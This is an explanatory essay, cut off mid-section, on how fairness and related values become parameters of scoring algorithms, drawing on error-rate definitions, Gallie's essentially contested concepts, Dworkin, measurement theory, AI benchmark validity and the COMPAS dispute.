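# Fairness, deservedness and privacy as parameters of algorithms, and what formal guarantees about them cover

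## What it means to make a value a parameter of an algorithm

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices base many decisions about people on the output of algorithms, and statistical agencies use algorithms to publish figures drawn from people's records. The designers of these systems have to decide questions that are not purely technical, such as what counts as treating applicants fairly, who has the stronger claim to a loan or a college place, and how much a published table may reveal about the people whose data it uses. Someone must answer these questions exactly before a program can run, whereas a human official can leave them partly open and judge each case.

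A parameter is anything the designer must fix before the algorithm can run. It can be a number, such as the largest difference in error rates allowed between men and women, or it can be a formula, a weight, or the group of people to which a formula applies. Fairness often becomes a limit on the difference between groups. Deservedness is the strength of a person's claim to a good or burden, based on merit, need, expected benefit or time spent waiting. It becomes a ranking score or a set of weights. Privacy becomes a number, written ε, that limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any published result.

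### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many of these systems are scoring models. A lender, for instance, takes several thousand old loans with a record of who repaid. A machine-learning procedure then searches a large family of possible rules for the one that would have made the fewest mistakes on those loans. That rule takes what the lender knows about a new applicant and returns a score. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions, treats the score as an estimate of the probability that the person has the property of interest. The property can be a future event, such as repayment, or a present fact, such as a mistake in a benefit claim.

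To turn scores into decisions, someone must choose a threshold, and the system then flags everyone who scores above it. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a model that sent welfare applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator.

The threshold depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, which data about the applicants cannot settle. Suppose that the score s is an accurate probability, that a wrong flag does harm F, and that a missed case does harm M. The expected harm is (1 − s)F from flagging the person and sM from leaving the person alone, so flagging is expected to do less harm whenever s exceeds F/(F + M). The threshold should therefore be 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if a wrong flag is four times as bad as a missed case.

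Because scores are imperfect, every realistic threshold leaves some errors. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 have the property, and the model flags 25 people, 20 of them correctly. It has then wrongly flagged 5 people, missed 10 who have the property, and correctly left 65 unflagged.

| | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) | 25 |
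| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 65 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The model has made 15 mistakes, an overall error of 15%. How often does it flag people wrongly? The table gives three answers, each with the same 5 people in the numerator:

- The false positive rate is 5/70, or about 7.1%: among people without the property, the share wrongly flagged.
- The false discovery rate is 5/25, or 20%: among people flagged, the share wrongly flagged.
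- The false positive share is 5/100, or 5%: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group.

All three are correct, and they suit different concerns. An applicant who has done nothing wrong will want to know the false positive rate. An investigator about to open a flagged file has more use for the false discovery rate, since the investigator knows only that the model flagged the person. A city worried about the number of needless investigations in a neighbourhood might look at the false positive share. Choosing among them is, as Lighthouse Reports puts it, "a question of values and context".

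The names are also easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the number of people flagged as its denominator, which is the usual definition of the false discovery rate. In the example above, that mistake would change the false positive rate from 7.1% to 20%.

The false negative rate, the share of actual positives that the model misses, is 10/30 here, or 33%. In some settings it matters more than any measure in the list. For example, when a flag means "creditworthy", the model harms people by failing to flag them when they would have repaid.

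### Fairness as a limit on a gap

Ordinary training pursues one goal, the smallest overall error. A designer who also wants some form of fairness can add a condition. For two groups, a and b, and the false positive rate, the problem becomes:

minimise err(h) over all rules h in H

subject to |FPR_a(h) − FPR_b(h)| ≤ γ

Here h is a candidate rule, H is the set of rules the procedure may search, err(h) is the share of people h misclassifies, and FPR_a(h) is the rule's false positive rate in group a. The tolerance γ (gamma) is the largest gap between the two groups' false positive rates that the designer will accept. At γ = 0.05, rates of 7% and 12% pass, but rates of 7% and 13% do not. At γ = 0 the rates must be identical, and at γ = 1 the condition excludes nothing, because two rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*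 (2019) uses this two-group form. The computer scientist Michael Kearns calls the tolerance "a knob or a parameter" in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), the Brookings Institution's transcript of a public discussion.

In an invented example of the parameter's effect, groups a and b each have 100 members, 70 of whom lack the property, and the search has narrowed to three rules. Rule 1 treats group a exactly as in the table above.

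| | Wrongly flagged in a (of 70) | Wrongly flagged in b (of 70) | Gap in false positive rates | All mistakes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5 | 15 | 14.3 points | 36 |
| Rule 2 | 6 | 10 | 5.7 points | 38 |
| Rule 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 42 |

With γ at 0.15 or higher, the procedure returns rule 1. With γ at 0.10 it returns rule 2, which makes two more mistakes, and with γ at 0.05 it returns rule 3, which makes six more. Two people who agree on every figure in the table could still want different rules because they prefer different values of γ.

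Lowering γ can only remove candidates from the search, so the smallest achievable error either stays the same or rises. How steeply it rises depends on the data. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) varied γ on four datasets about crime in small communities, bar exam results, school performance and income. They found that fairness could often be improved substantially with little loss of accuracy. They measured both on the training data, so the result is weaker evidence about new cases than about those datasets.

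A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property, called its specification, under certain assumptions. For example, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) proves that its algorithm returns a rule that approximately satisfies the fairness condition and has the lowest error that condition allows, up to terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows.

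### Where the value enters

Choosing γ is only part of the value judgement, because the number means little without the formula around it. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) also minimises overall error subject to a setting called γ, but there γ is a ceiling on each group's error rate, not a limit on the gap between groups. Groups with error rates of 30% and 31% would pass a gap limit of 0.05 but fail a ceiling of 0.25. Groups with rates of 4% and 12% would fail the gap limit but pass the ceiling. Choosing between the two formulas therefore means deciding whether to limit inequality between groups or the error rate of the worst-off group.

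Less visible details of a formula matter too, such as how it weights groups by size. In their 2018 study, Kearns and colleagues multiply the difference between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population that belongs to the group and lacks the property. The product must not exceed γ. One reason for such a weight is that small groups' error rates are hard to estimate reliably, but the weight has a large effect. If γ is 0.01, a group whose share is 40% may differ from the overall rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, while a group whose share is 2% may differ by up to 50. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) weights gaps in overall error by group size in a similar way. Anyone who thinks fairness matters most for small minorities would have reason to object to the weight, whatever the value of γ.

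The choice of groups is another parameter. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population split evenly by race and by gender, and a model that selects only black men and white women. The model selects half of each race and half of each gender, so separate checks on race and gender show no disparity, even though it selects every black man and no black woman. In the 2018 experiments on real data, models that equalised false positive rates for single attributes often left milder but still substantial gaps for combinations of them.

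Someone has to choose which subgroups to protect, because any imperfect model is unfair to at least one conceivable subgroup, the one made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues add two choices that come before any of the formulas: the population and the set of available actions. A pretrial risk model scores people whom the police have arrested, so a check for fairness among them will miss unfairness in who gets arrested. If the only available actions are to detain or release, the formula can compare how often each group is detained, but it cannot account for the omission of other options, such as texting people a reminder of their court date.

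The mathematics also takes some inputs as given. The error term err(h) compares predictions with labels, the recorded answers in the training data. These labels often stand in for something else, as arrests do for crimes or medical costs for severity of illness. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate that group's offending, and a rule can satisfy the constraint on the recorded labels while badly violating it when judged by who actually offended. The error term also weighs every mistake equally, so wrongly refusing a loan for someone's education counts the same as wrongly refusing a loan of similar size for a holiday home. That equal weighting is a moral assumption, though few designers would think of it as one.

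Some definitions of fairness compare individuals rather than groups, and require that similar people receive similar treatment. They need a similarity measure, a function that gives how different any two people are for the purpose at hand. Someone has to supply this measure separately, and choosing it involves most of the moral judgment, because it determines which differences between people may affect their treatment.

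### The case for explicit values

The best-known argument for writing such choices down comes from Kearns and his University of Pennsylvania colleague Aaron Roth, in their book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). *Ethical Algorithm Design*, their short summary of the book, argues that biased algorithms usually result from the standard training method, not from biased programmers. Training searches an enormous family of rules for the one that scores best on a single objective, and there is no reason to expect that rule to have any property the objective leaves out.

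*The Ethical Algorithm* (Kearns, 2019), a talk on the book, illustrates this with college admissions. A college wants to predict success from school grades and scores on the SAT, an entrance test. In the majority group, a straight line on a graph of grades against scores separates the students who succeeded from those who did not, with few exceptions. A much smaller second group is slightly better qualified, but its test scores are lower across the board, perhaps because its families cannot pay for coaching and repeat attempts. A different line would separate that group perfectly. The single line with the least total error is roughly the majority's line, and it rejects every qualified applicant from the minority. This happens without anyone intending it, because the minority contributes too few cases to affect the total.

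In this example the false rejection rate is 100% in one group and close to zero in the other. Kearns says that to describe this result as a solution of the constrained problem, the knob "has to be set at 100 percent". More generally, minimising error with no fairness condition is the same mathematical problem as minimising error with γ = 1, so a designer who leaves out the constraint has accepted the setting that imposes no limit. Kearns told the journalist Daniel Akst that refusing to look at a tradeoff does not make it go away, and that a designer who ignores it may end up worse on both accuracy and fairness.

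The equivalence is exact, but it holds separately for every formula one could have written, so even a designer who adds one fairness constraint leaves dozens of others at "no limit". The argument therefore shows that omitting a constraint has consequences, but not which constraints should be included. Some people would omit a limit on the gap in false positive rates on principle. Under what Mitchell and colleagues call single-threshold fairness, a decision is fair if people with the same score get the same treatment, whatever their group. Someone who sets no limit on the gap for this reason is applying a conception of fairness, so it would be odd to call the omission neglect.

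In the discussion published by the Brookings Institution, Roth says that a fairness constraint necessarily reduces accuracy only in an idealised world where the data are perfect and the objective is the right one. Real systems are often far from that, and better data can then improve both fairness and accuracy. Kearns replies that better data cost money. His own admissions example also supports Roth's point, because a separate line for each group would be both fairer and more accurate. But that rule uses group membership as an input, which many laws forbid where the groups are racial. Part of the accuracy that fairness seems to sacrifice is therefore lost because of the limits placed on H, the family of permitted rules.

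Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that the accepted definitions of fairness and privacy are imperfect proxies for these values and create a false impression that a system already embodies them. In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) grant that formal models can expose legitimate disagreements, but warn that modellers build in their own normative assumptions and leave out effects that are hard to express mathematically.

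Kearns and Roth concede much of this. They say that no single formal definition could capture everything people mean by privacy, and that people, not algorithms, should choose the definitions. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether, in practice, a precise formula tends to encourage debate about a value or end it. A formula does at least give people something specific to debate. A computer scientist can plot the lowest achievable error for each setting of γ, and at that point, in Kearns's words, "science has to stop and policy has to start". The plot doesn't show which setting to choose, and a more accurate plot wouldn't either, because fairness is an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people dispute for respectable reasons.

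## How a dispute about a value differs from a dispute about a measurement

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" in a 1956 paper of that name, by comparing two remarks about a picture. People who disagree about "This picture is painted in oils" agree on what the words mean, and a test of the paint would settle whether the painter used oils or tempera. Two critics who disagree about "This picture is a work of art" may already agree about the materials, the date, the painter's intentions and the public's reaction, so a test of the paint would not settle their dispute.

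Gallie found the same pattern in arguments about democracy, social justice and what it means to live a Christian life. He accepted that, as people usually assume, the parties to an endless dispute are often rationalising their interests and tastes or are philosophically confused. But he thought that some endless disputes are genuine, and that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain them even though no argument can resolve them.

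### A championship without points

Gallie's main illustration is an invented bowling game similar to skittles. Each team specialises in one aspect of bowling, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. The champions are whichever team plays the game best, but there are no points, no official judges and no end of the season. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest crowd is in effect the champion. Supporters of the other teams admit this, but because they believe their own team is playing best, they still call it the true champions and try to win over undecided spectators. The teams therefore compete over the standard for the title as well as the title itself.

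A points system would end the argument only by adopting one crowd's view of the game. If a fast ball earned five points and a straight one earned two, supporters of the straight bowlers would dispute the points. Gallie thought that a quantitative system would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate in such a game. A designer who writes a fairness formula into a program still has to provide a quantitative system.

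Gallie set seven conditions for calling a concept "essentially contested". Most of them also apply to arguments about whether a scoring model is fair, though he did not discuss algorithms.

| Condition | In the championship | In a dispute about a scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisive: the word credits a valued achievement | To call a team "the champions" is to praise it | To call a model "fair" is to commend it |
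| Internally complex: the achievement has several parts | Every throw has some speed, direction and height | Every model has several error rates and at least one threshold |
| Variously describable: people can rank the parts differently | One crowd puts speed first, another direction | One person puts equal false positive rates first, another the same threshold for everyone |
| Open: new circumstances can change what the achievement requires, in ways nobody can predict | A slow alley changes what counts as great fast bowling | A new option, such as texting people a reminder of their court date, changes what a fair pretrial system can offer |
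| Used against rival uses: each side knows that others apply different standards, and has some appreciation of them | Supporters defend their team's style against the other styles | Vendors and critics defend different formulas |
| Derived from a shared exemplar | All the teams developed their styles by imitating the same earlier players | All sides start from cases that they agree are unfair |
| Plausibly improved by competition | Fast bowlers get better because they want to win over the other crowds | Rival formulas may expose harms that a single accepted formula would hide |

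Gallie admitted that his examples fit his conditions imperfectly. Art, for example, has no single founding tradition for everyone to imitate. Neither does fairness, and it is unclear whether competition between formulas improves anything. Fairness fits the other five conditions well, as does social justice. Gallie thought people mainly describe social justice either as giving people what they have earned or as sharing out what people produce together so that everyone who cooperates can live a worthwhile life.

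Descriptive concepts can also be complex, so Gallie explains in a footnote why the word has to express praise. An observer can describe a ball's flight by its speed first and its direction second, or the other way round. Both descriptions report the same facts, so it would be absurd to insist on one order without some evidential or methodological reason. The order matters when describing an achievement, because putting speed first also recommends speed to players and spectators. Experience might still lead everyone to prefer the same order, but openness makes that unlikely, because tomorrow's match may reveal unnoticed strengths in any team's play.

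Gallie called it only a "suspicion" that no purely descriptive concept is complex, variously describable and open in his sense. The concept of a species may be a counterexample. Biologists define species by interbreeding, by ancestry or by form, and for each definition they keep discovering organisms that are hard to classify. But they can use one definition for mammals and another for bacteria without leaving anyone worse off. The dispute becomes more like Gallie's championship when a law protects endangered species, because the definition then affects which animals get protection.

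### Concept and conception

In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books about how judges should read the United States Constitution, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an example that helps explain what the rivals have in common if they apply different standards. Suppose a parent tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind but expects the children to apply the instruction beyond them, including to situations that nobody has foreseen. If a child later shows that something the parent had thought fair was unfair, the parent will say that the instruction covered it all along.

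In Dworkin's terms, the parent has appealed to the *concept* of fairness. The parent would have laid down a *conception* by listing rulings on the hard cases, or by telling the children to settle them by Bentham's utilitarian ethics. People share the concept if they agree on many standard cases of unfairness and use these to test more controversial ones. Their conceptions are rival theories of why the standard cases are unfair. The standard cases serve roughly the same purpose as Gallie's exemplar, since they make it plausible that the rivals are arguing about the same thing.

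Dworkin applied the distinction to the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments. Capital punishment was standard practice when the ban became law. That would settle whether the ban allows it if the drafters had laid down their own conception of cruelty. If they were appealing to the concept, later judges must work out for themselves what is cruel. Dworkin added that it is a mistake to call such clauses vague. They would be vague if they were failed attempts to state a conception, but adding detail cannot make an appeal to a concept more precise.

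A designer who limits the gap between groups' false positive rates to 5 percentage points has specified a conception of fairness. If someone later convinces the designer that a result within this limit is unfair, the specification has to be rewritten, because the designer cannot say, as the parent could, that it covered the case all along.

### Constructs and measures

Two computer scientists who draw on the methods of social science, Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, approach these arguments from the theory of measurement. They begin with height, which seems to be about as easy to measure as anything. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

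ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the person's true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors are independent and centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches h. When a single reading is typically off by 1 cm, the average of 100 readings is typically off by about 0.1 cm.

Even so, someone has to decide what counts as height. Shoes add height that may matter in ergonomics, and a wheelchair user's sitting height may be more relevant than their standing height. Errors also do not always average out to zero. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. If men overstated theirs by 2 cm on average, the average from a million men's profiles would be very precise but 2 cm too high.

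Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure. It is a construct, so researchers have to infer it from observable things such as income, wealth, education and occupation. The simplest measure is income alone, but that would rank a wealthy artist with a low income too low. Income itself is easy to mismeasure. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so it could count two monthly payments of £1,000, one on March 30 and one on April 29, as £2,000 of monthly income. The claimant then lost benefits.

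*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach describe several kinds of evidence for it. Researchers can check whether the measure omits anything relevant, agrees with other well-tested measures of the same construct, or accidentally captures a different one. They can also examine what happens to people when institutions act on the measure. Separately, a measure should be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. A model of teacher effectiveness scored one New York teacher, who had more than 26 years' experience, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. People with very different ideas of good teaching could agree that something was wrong with the score.

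Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as an essentially contested construct, one that people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A critic of a fairness formula may therefore be objecting either that it poorly measures its designers' conception of fairness or that the designers chose the wrong conception. Jacobs and Wallach hold that the best-known arguments over fairness formulas are "debates about values", although they look like disagreements about measurement.

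Jacobs and Wallach give the example of the argument between group and individual definitions of fairness. A model can satisfy a group formula and still treat particular members of the group badly. Someone who thinks fairness is about individuals will see this as a serious omission, while someone who thinks it is about groups can accept every detail of the example and keep the formula. Jacobs and Wallach also interpret the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, as a disagreement about what fairness means. They worry that when people argue about values in mathematical terms, the people most affected by the system cannot easily join in.

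Some arguments about fairness formulas are still about measurement. People may agree that innocent people in each group should face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, but disagree on the factual question of whether arrest records correctly identify who was innocent.

### What more facts would settle

A rough test for telling the two kinds of dispute apart is whether both sides would still disagree if they knew every relevant fact. A "fact" here is anything people can state without using the contested word, such as who repaid a loan, who was ill, or how often the model wrongly flagged members of each group. If the disagreement would disappear, it was about measurement or some other matter of fact. If it would remain, it may be about a value, a conflict of interests, or a misunderstanding in which the two sides mean different things by the same word.

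An algorithm used in American health care shows how the test works. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one typical of those in wide use. The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, but its developers built it to predict health-care costs.

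Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified for enrolment everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

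To find out how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being exchanged were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was unequal access to care. Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". Average costs alone would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540). But Black patients also had more active chronic illnesses (an average of 1.9 against 1.2), so their cost per illness was lower, at about $4,400 against $6,300. The comparison is crude, because some illnesses cost far more to treat than others, but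 it shows how a group can have higher costs and still receive less care for its level of illness.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a study of how to choose the inputs to risk scores, treats this as a case of label bias, in which the outcome recorded in the training data differs systematically from the outcome of interest. More data of the same kind would not have removed the bias. If two equally ill patients incur costs of $10,000 and $7,000 because one has better access to doctors, even a perfect predictor of cost would rank them differently.

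Once the researchers had shown this, the manufacturer did not defend the old target. It confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a new target, which combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, without anyone having to change their mind about the programme's purpose. On one measure, the new target removed more than 80% of the bias.

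Evidence could settle the matter because the parties already agreed that the programme should target need. If an insurer had wanted the programme purely to save money, the same figures would not have shown that predicting costs was a mistake. Agreement on need still leaves other questions open. The health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most. If a trial showed that moderately ill patients benefit more, some people would give them the places and others would still favour the sickest, even though both sides accepted the trial. Measuring need can also cause disagreement. A plain count of chronic conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure, and doctors who agree on every diagnosis might weight the two conditions differently.

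### Objections to the distinction

Gallie considers the objection that the parties to a so-called contested concept are merely confused. In his example of a championship, one team may be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, so that "the champions" is one label for two aims that never conflicted. Something like this happens with fairness. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes how lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists use the word for different ideas, and how members of each discipline tend to expect their own kind of rigour to convince the others. The paper attributes part of the rancour over COMPAS to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness. To prevent such "needless arguments", it proposes a shared set of questions for working out what each speaker means.

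Gallie replied that the teams are playing the same game if they have all developed their styles from the same exemplar. For fairness, another, simpler check is to give each conception its own name and see whether the argument stops. Suppose two advisers to a court stop saying "fair" and speak only of "equal false positive rates" and "the same threshold for everyone". Their argument will end if they were merely confused about the word, but they may well still disagree about which rule the court should use, since it can use only one. Mulligan and colleagues themselves say that some of the terms they study are essentially contested. Their questions could remove misunderstandings and make any remaining disagreement clearer.

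Another complaint is that the label is too easy to apply. In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that legal writers had come to use "essentially contested" for any heated dispute that seems unlikely to end. Gallie used "essentially" to mean that the disagreement is about the core of the concept and not only its edges. Lawyers might argue for years about whether a person who spends half of each week in another city is a "resident" for welfare benefits, but that dispute is about the edges, because nobody doubts that someone who lives in the city all year is a resident.

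Waldron's point is a good reason to use the label sparingly, but fairness seems to qualify. Suppose a model flags innocent members of one group twice as often as innocent members of another, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Some people consider this unfair, and others consider the model fair because a flag means the same thing for everyone. Neither side considers it a borderline case. Privacy plausibly qualifies for the same reason.

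A harder objection to answer comes from within measurement theory, where Jacobs and Wallach insist that measuring always involves values. A designer who sets the height of a kitchen counter by people's standing height has given less weight to wheelchair users, and the developers of COMPAS made a consequential choice when they counted arrests as reoffending. If every measurement involves value judgements, no dispute may seem to be purely about measurement.

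That is probably true of most real disputes, but people can still ask separately how well a measure captures a given target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health needs, and whether that target is the right one. Values affect which measurements people choose to make and which errors they consider worth correcting. But people cannot use a theory of justice to show that the Black patients had fewer than 4.8 recorded conditions.

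Disputes about values and disputes about measurements are harder to separate for constructs such as merit. Jacobs and Wallach note that some work on individual fairness assumes a designer can measure an applicant's "quality" directly and without error. It may be impossible to define quality without also saying what deserves a reward. If so, a complaint about the measure is partly a complaint about the value.

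A dispute about a value may have a correct answer even if it continues after all the facts are settled. The parent in Dworkin's example assumes this, because telling children to be fair, rather than to do as they like, sets a standard they can fail to meet. On this view, one conception of fairness is better than the others, and people who hold the others are mistaken.

The test is compatible with this view, because it concerns how people could settle a dispute, not whether there is a truth to find. If there is a correct conception of fairness, people will have to find it by moral argument, not from error rates alone. Gallie also allowed that such arguments can be more or less rational. He imagines a spectator who is close to changing sides and then sees the fast team show more clearly than ever what is valuable in its style. The performance can give this spectator a good reason to switch,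 even though committed supporters of the other teams are merely impressed. In the same way, learning how a formula treats real applicants might reasonably change someone's conception of fairness. Gallie contrasted this with science, where accepted methods usually establish one theory over its rivals eventually.

### Contested definitions in AI benchmarks

Researchers who test AI systems face the same problem when they try to measure qualities such as safety or bias. Their usual tool is a benchmark, a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for large language models at leading conferences. For each article, 29 experts recorded, among other things, whether it defined what it was measuring and whether the definition was widely accepted.

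More than a fifth of the articles gave no definition. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the other articles to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

The figure for contested definitions is approximate. The study's appendix lists 225 contested definitions, slightly more than the 203 widely agreed ones, and 27 missing ones, for a total of 455 entries from 445 articles. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. "About half" is therefore a safer summary. The study also uses "contested" more broadly than Gallie does, since it includes technical terms that researchers have simply not yet standardised.

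Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite the review to support their claim that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The claim goes further than the evidence, because a benchmark with a disputed definition can still be a good measure of what it defines, if the definition is explicit. They also describe a way to make definitions explicit, taken from recent work by Wallach and others. Researchers start with a *background concept*, which includes all the meanings people give a term, and choose from it a *systematised concept*, a definition for one particular purpose. Only then do they design the test. The distinction is close to Dworkin's between a concept and a conception.

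Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Two benchmarks for the same quality should rank the models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning mostly did, but the rankings from different benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, often had little or no relation to each other. These benchmarks may be poor measures, or they may be good measures of different conceptions of the same quality. Desai and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which without a precise account of what each benchmark was meant to measure.

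In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. This looks like a measurement problem, because people with different conceptions of bias could agree that a test of bias should not mainly measure reasoning.

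DecodingTrust-Fair is a less clear case. In this test, a model uses a person's race, gender, age, education and other details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, and its score worsens as the gap between groups in the rate of "yes" answers grows. Models that did well on tests of knowledge tended to do worse here, possibly because they draw on what they know about real differences in income. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal predictions for each group can accept that result, while someone who thinks it requires accurate predictions will regard the test as faulty. Testing more models would not settle their disagreement.

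## Fairness as a constraint, and why its definitions conflict

People who agree that a scoring model should treat groups equally can still disagree about what has to be equal. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven candidates, but four definitions are enough to follow the main dispute.

| Definition | What must be the same in each group | The conception of fairness behind it |
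|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people the model flags | Groups should receive a benefit or burden in proportion to their size |
| Predictive parity | Precision: among people flagged, the share who have the property | A flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone |
| Error-rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | People who are alike in fact should run the same risk of a mistake |
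| Calibration | Among people with any given score, the share who have the property | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |

Precision is one minus the false discovery rate.

Statistical parity takes no account of who actually has the property. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would fail to repay a loan, a model that predicted every case correctly would flag the groups at those different rates and so violate statistical parity. Hedden reports that many researchers reject it for this reason. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want to accept groups in equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

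Calibrated scores can violate predictive parity because calibration concerns each score separately, while predictive parity pools everyone above the threshold. Suppose a model flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and in both groups a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of the predicted outcome and 0.9 means a 90% chance. If most flagged members of one group score 0.9 and most flagged members of the other score 0.6, a flag will be correct more often in the first group.

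### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with public records of their new arrests over the next two years. It counts a new arrest as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a flag.

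| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged.

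Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, because a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers showed that the scores were also roughly calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Neither defence contradicts ProPublica's error rates. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of the debate by one of the researchers who later studied the conflict mathematically, describes the dispute as a disagreement about how to measure bias, not about the data.

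Some critics objected that a cutoff of 5 is too low. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the disparity grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely flagged. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a more serious mistake, which left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the precision figures, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its charge.

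### How unequal base rates produce the conflict

Chouldechova showed that some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable once COMPAS had predictive parity. The argument requires only counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN have the property and (1 − p)N lack it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the property whom the model flags, and positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision.

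1. The model correctly flags TPR × pN people.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a precision of 80%, for example, that is 0.2/0.8, or one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

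If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ.

Here is the calculation for two invented groups of 1,000 people, with precision and true positive rate both at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
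| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Lack the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

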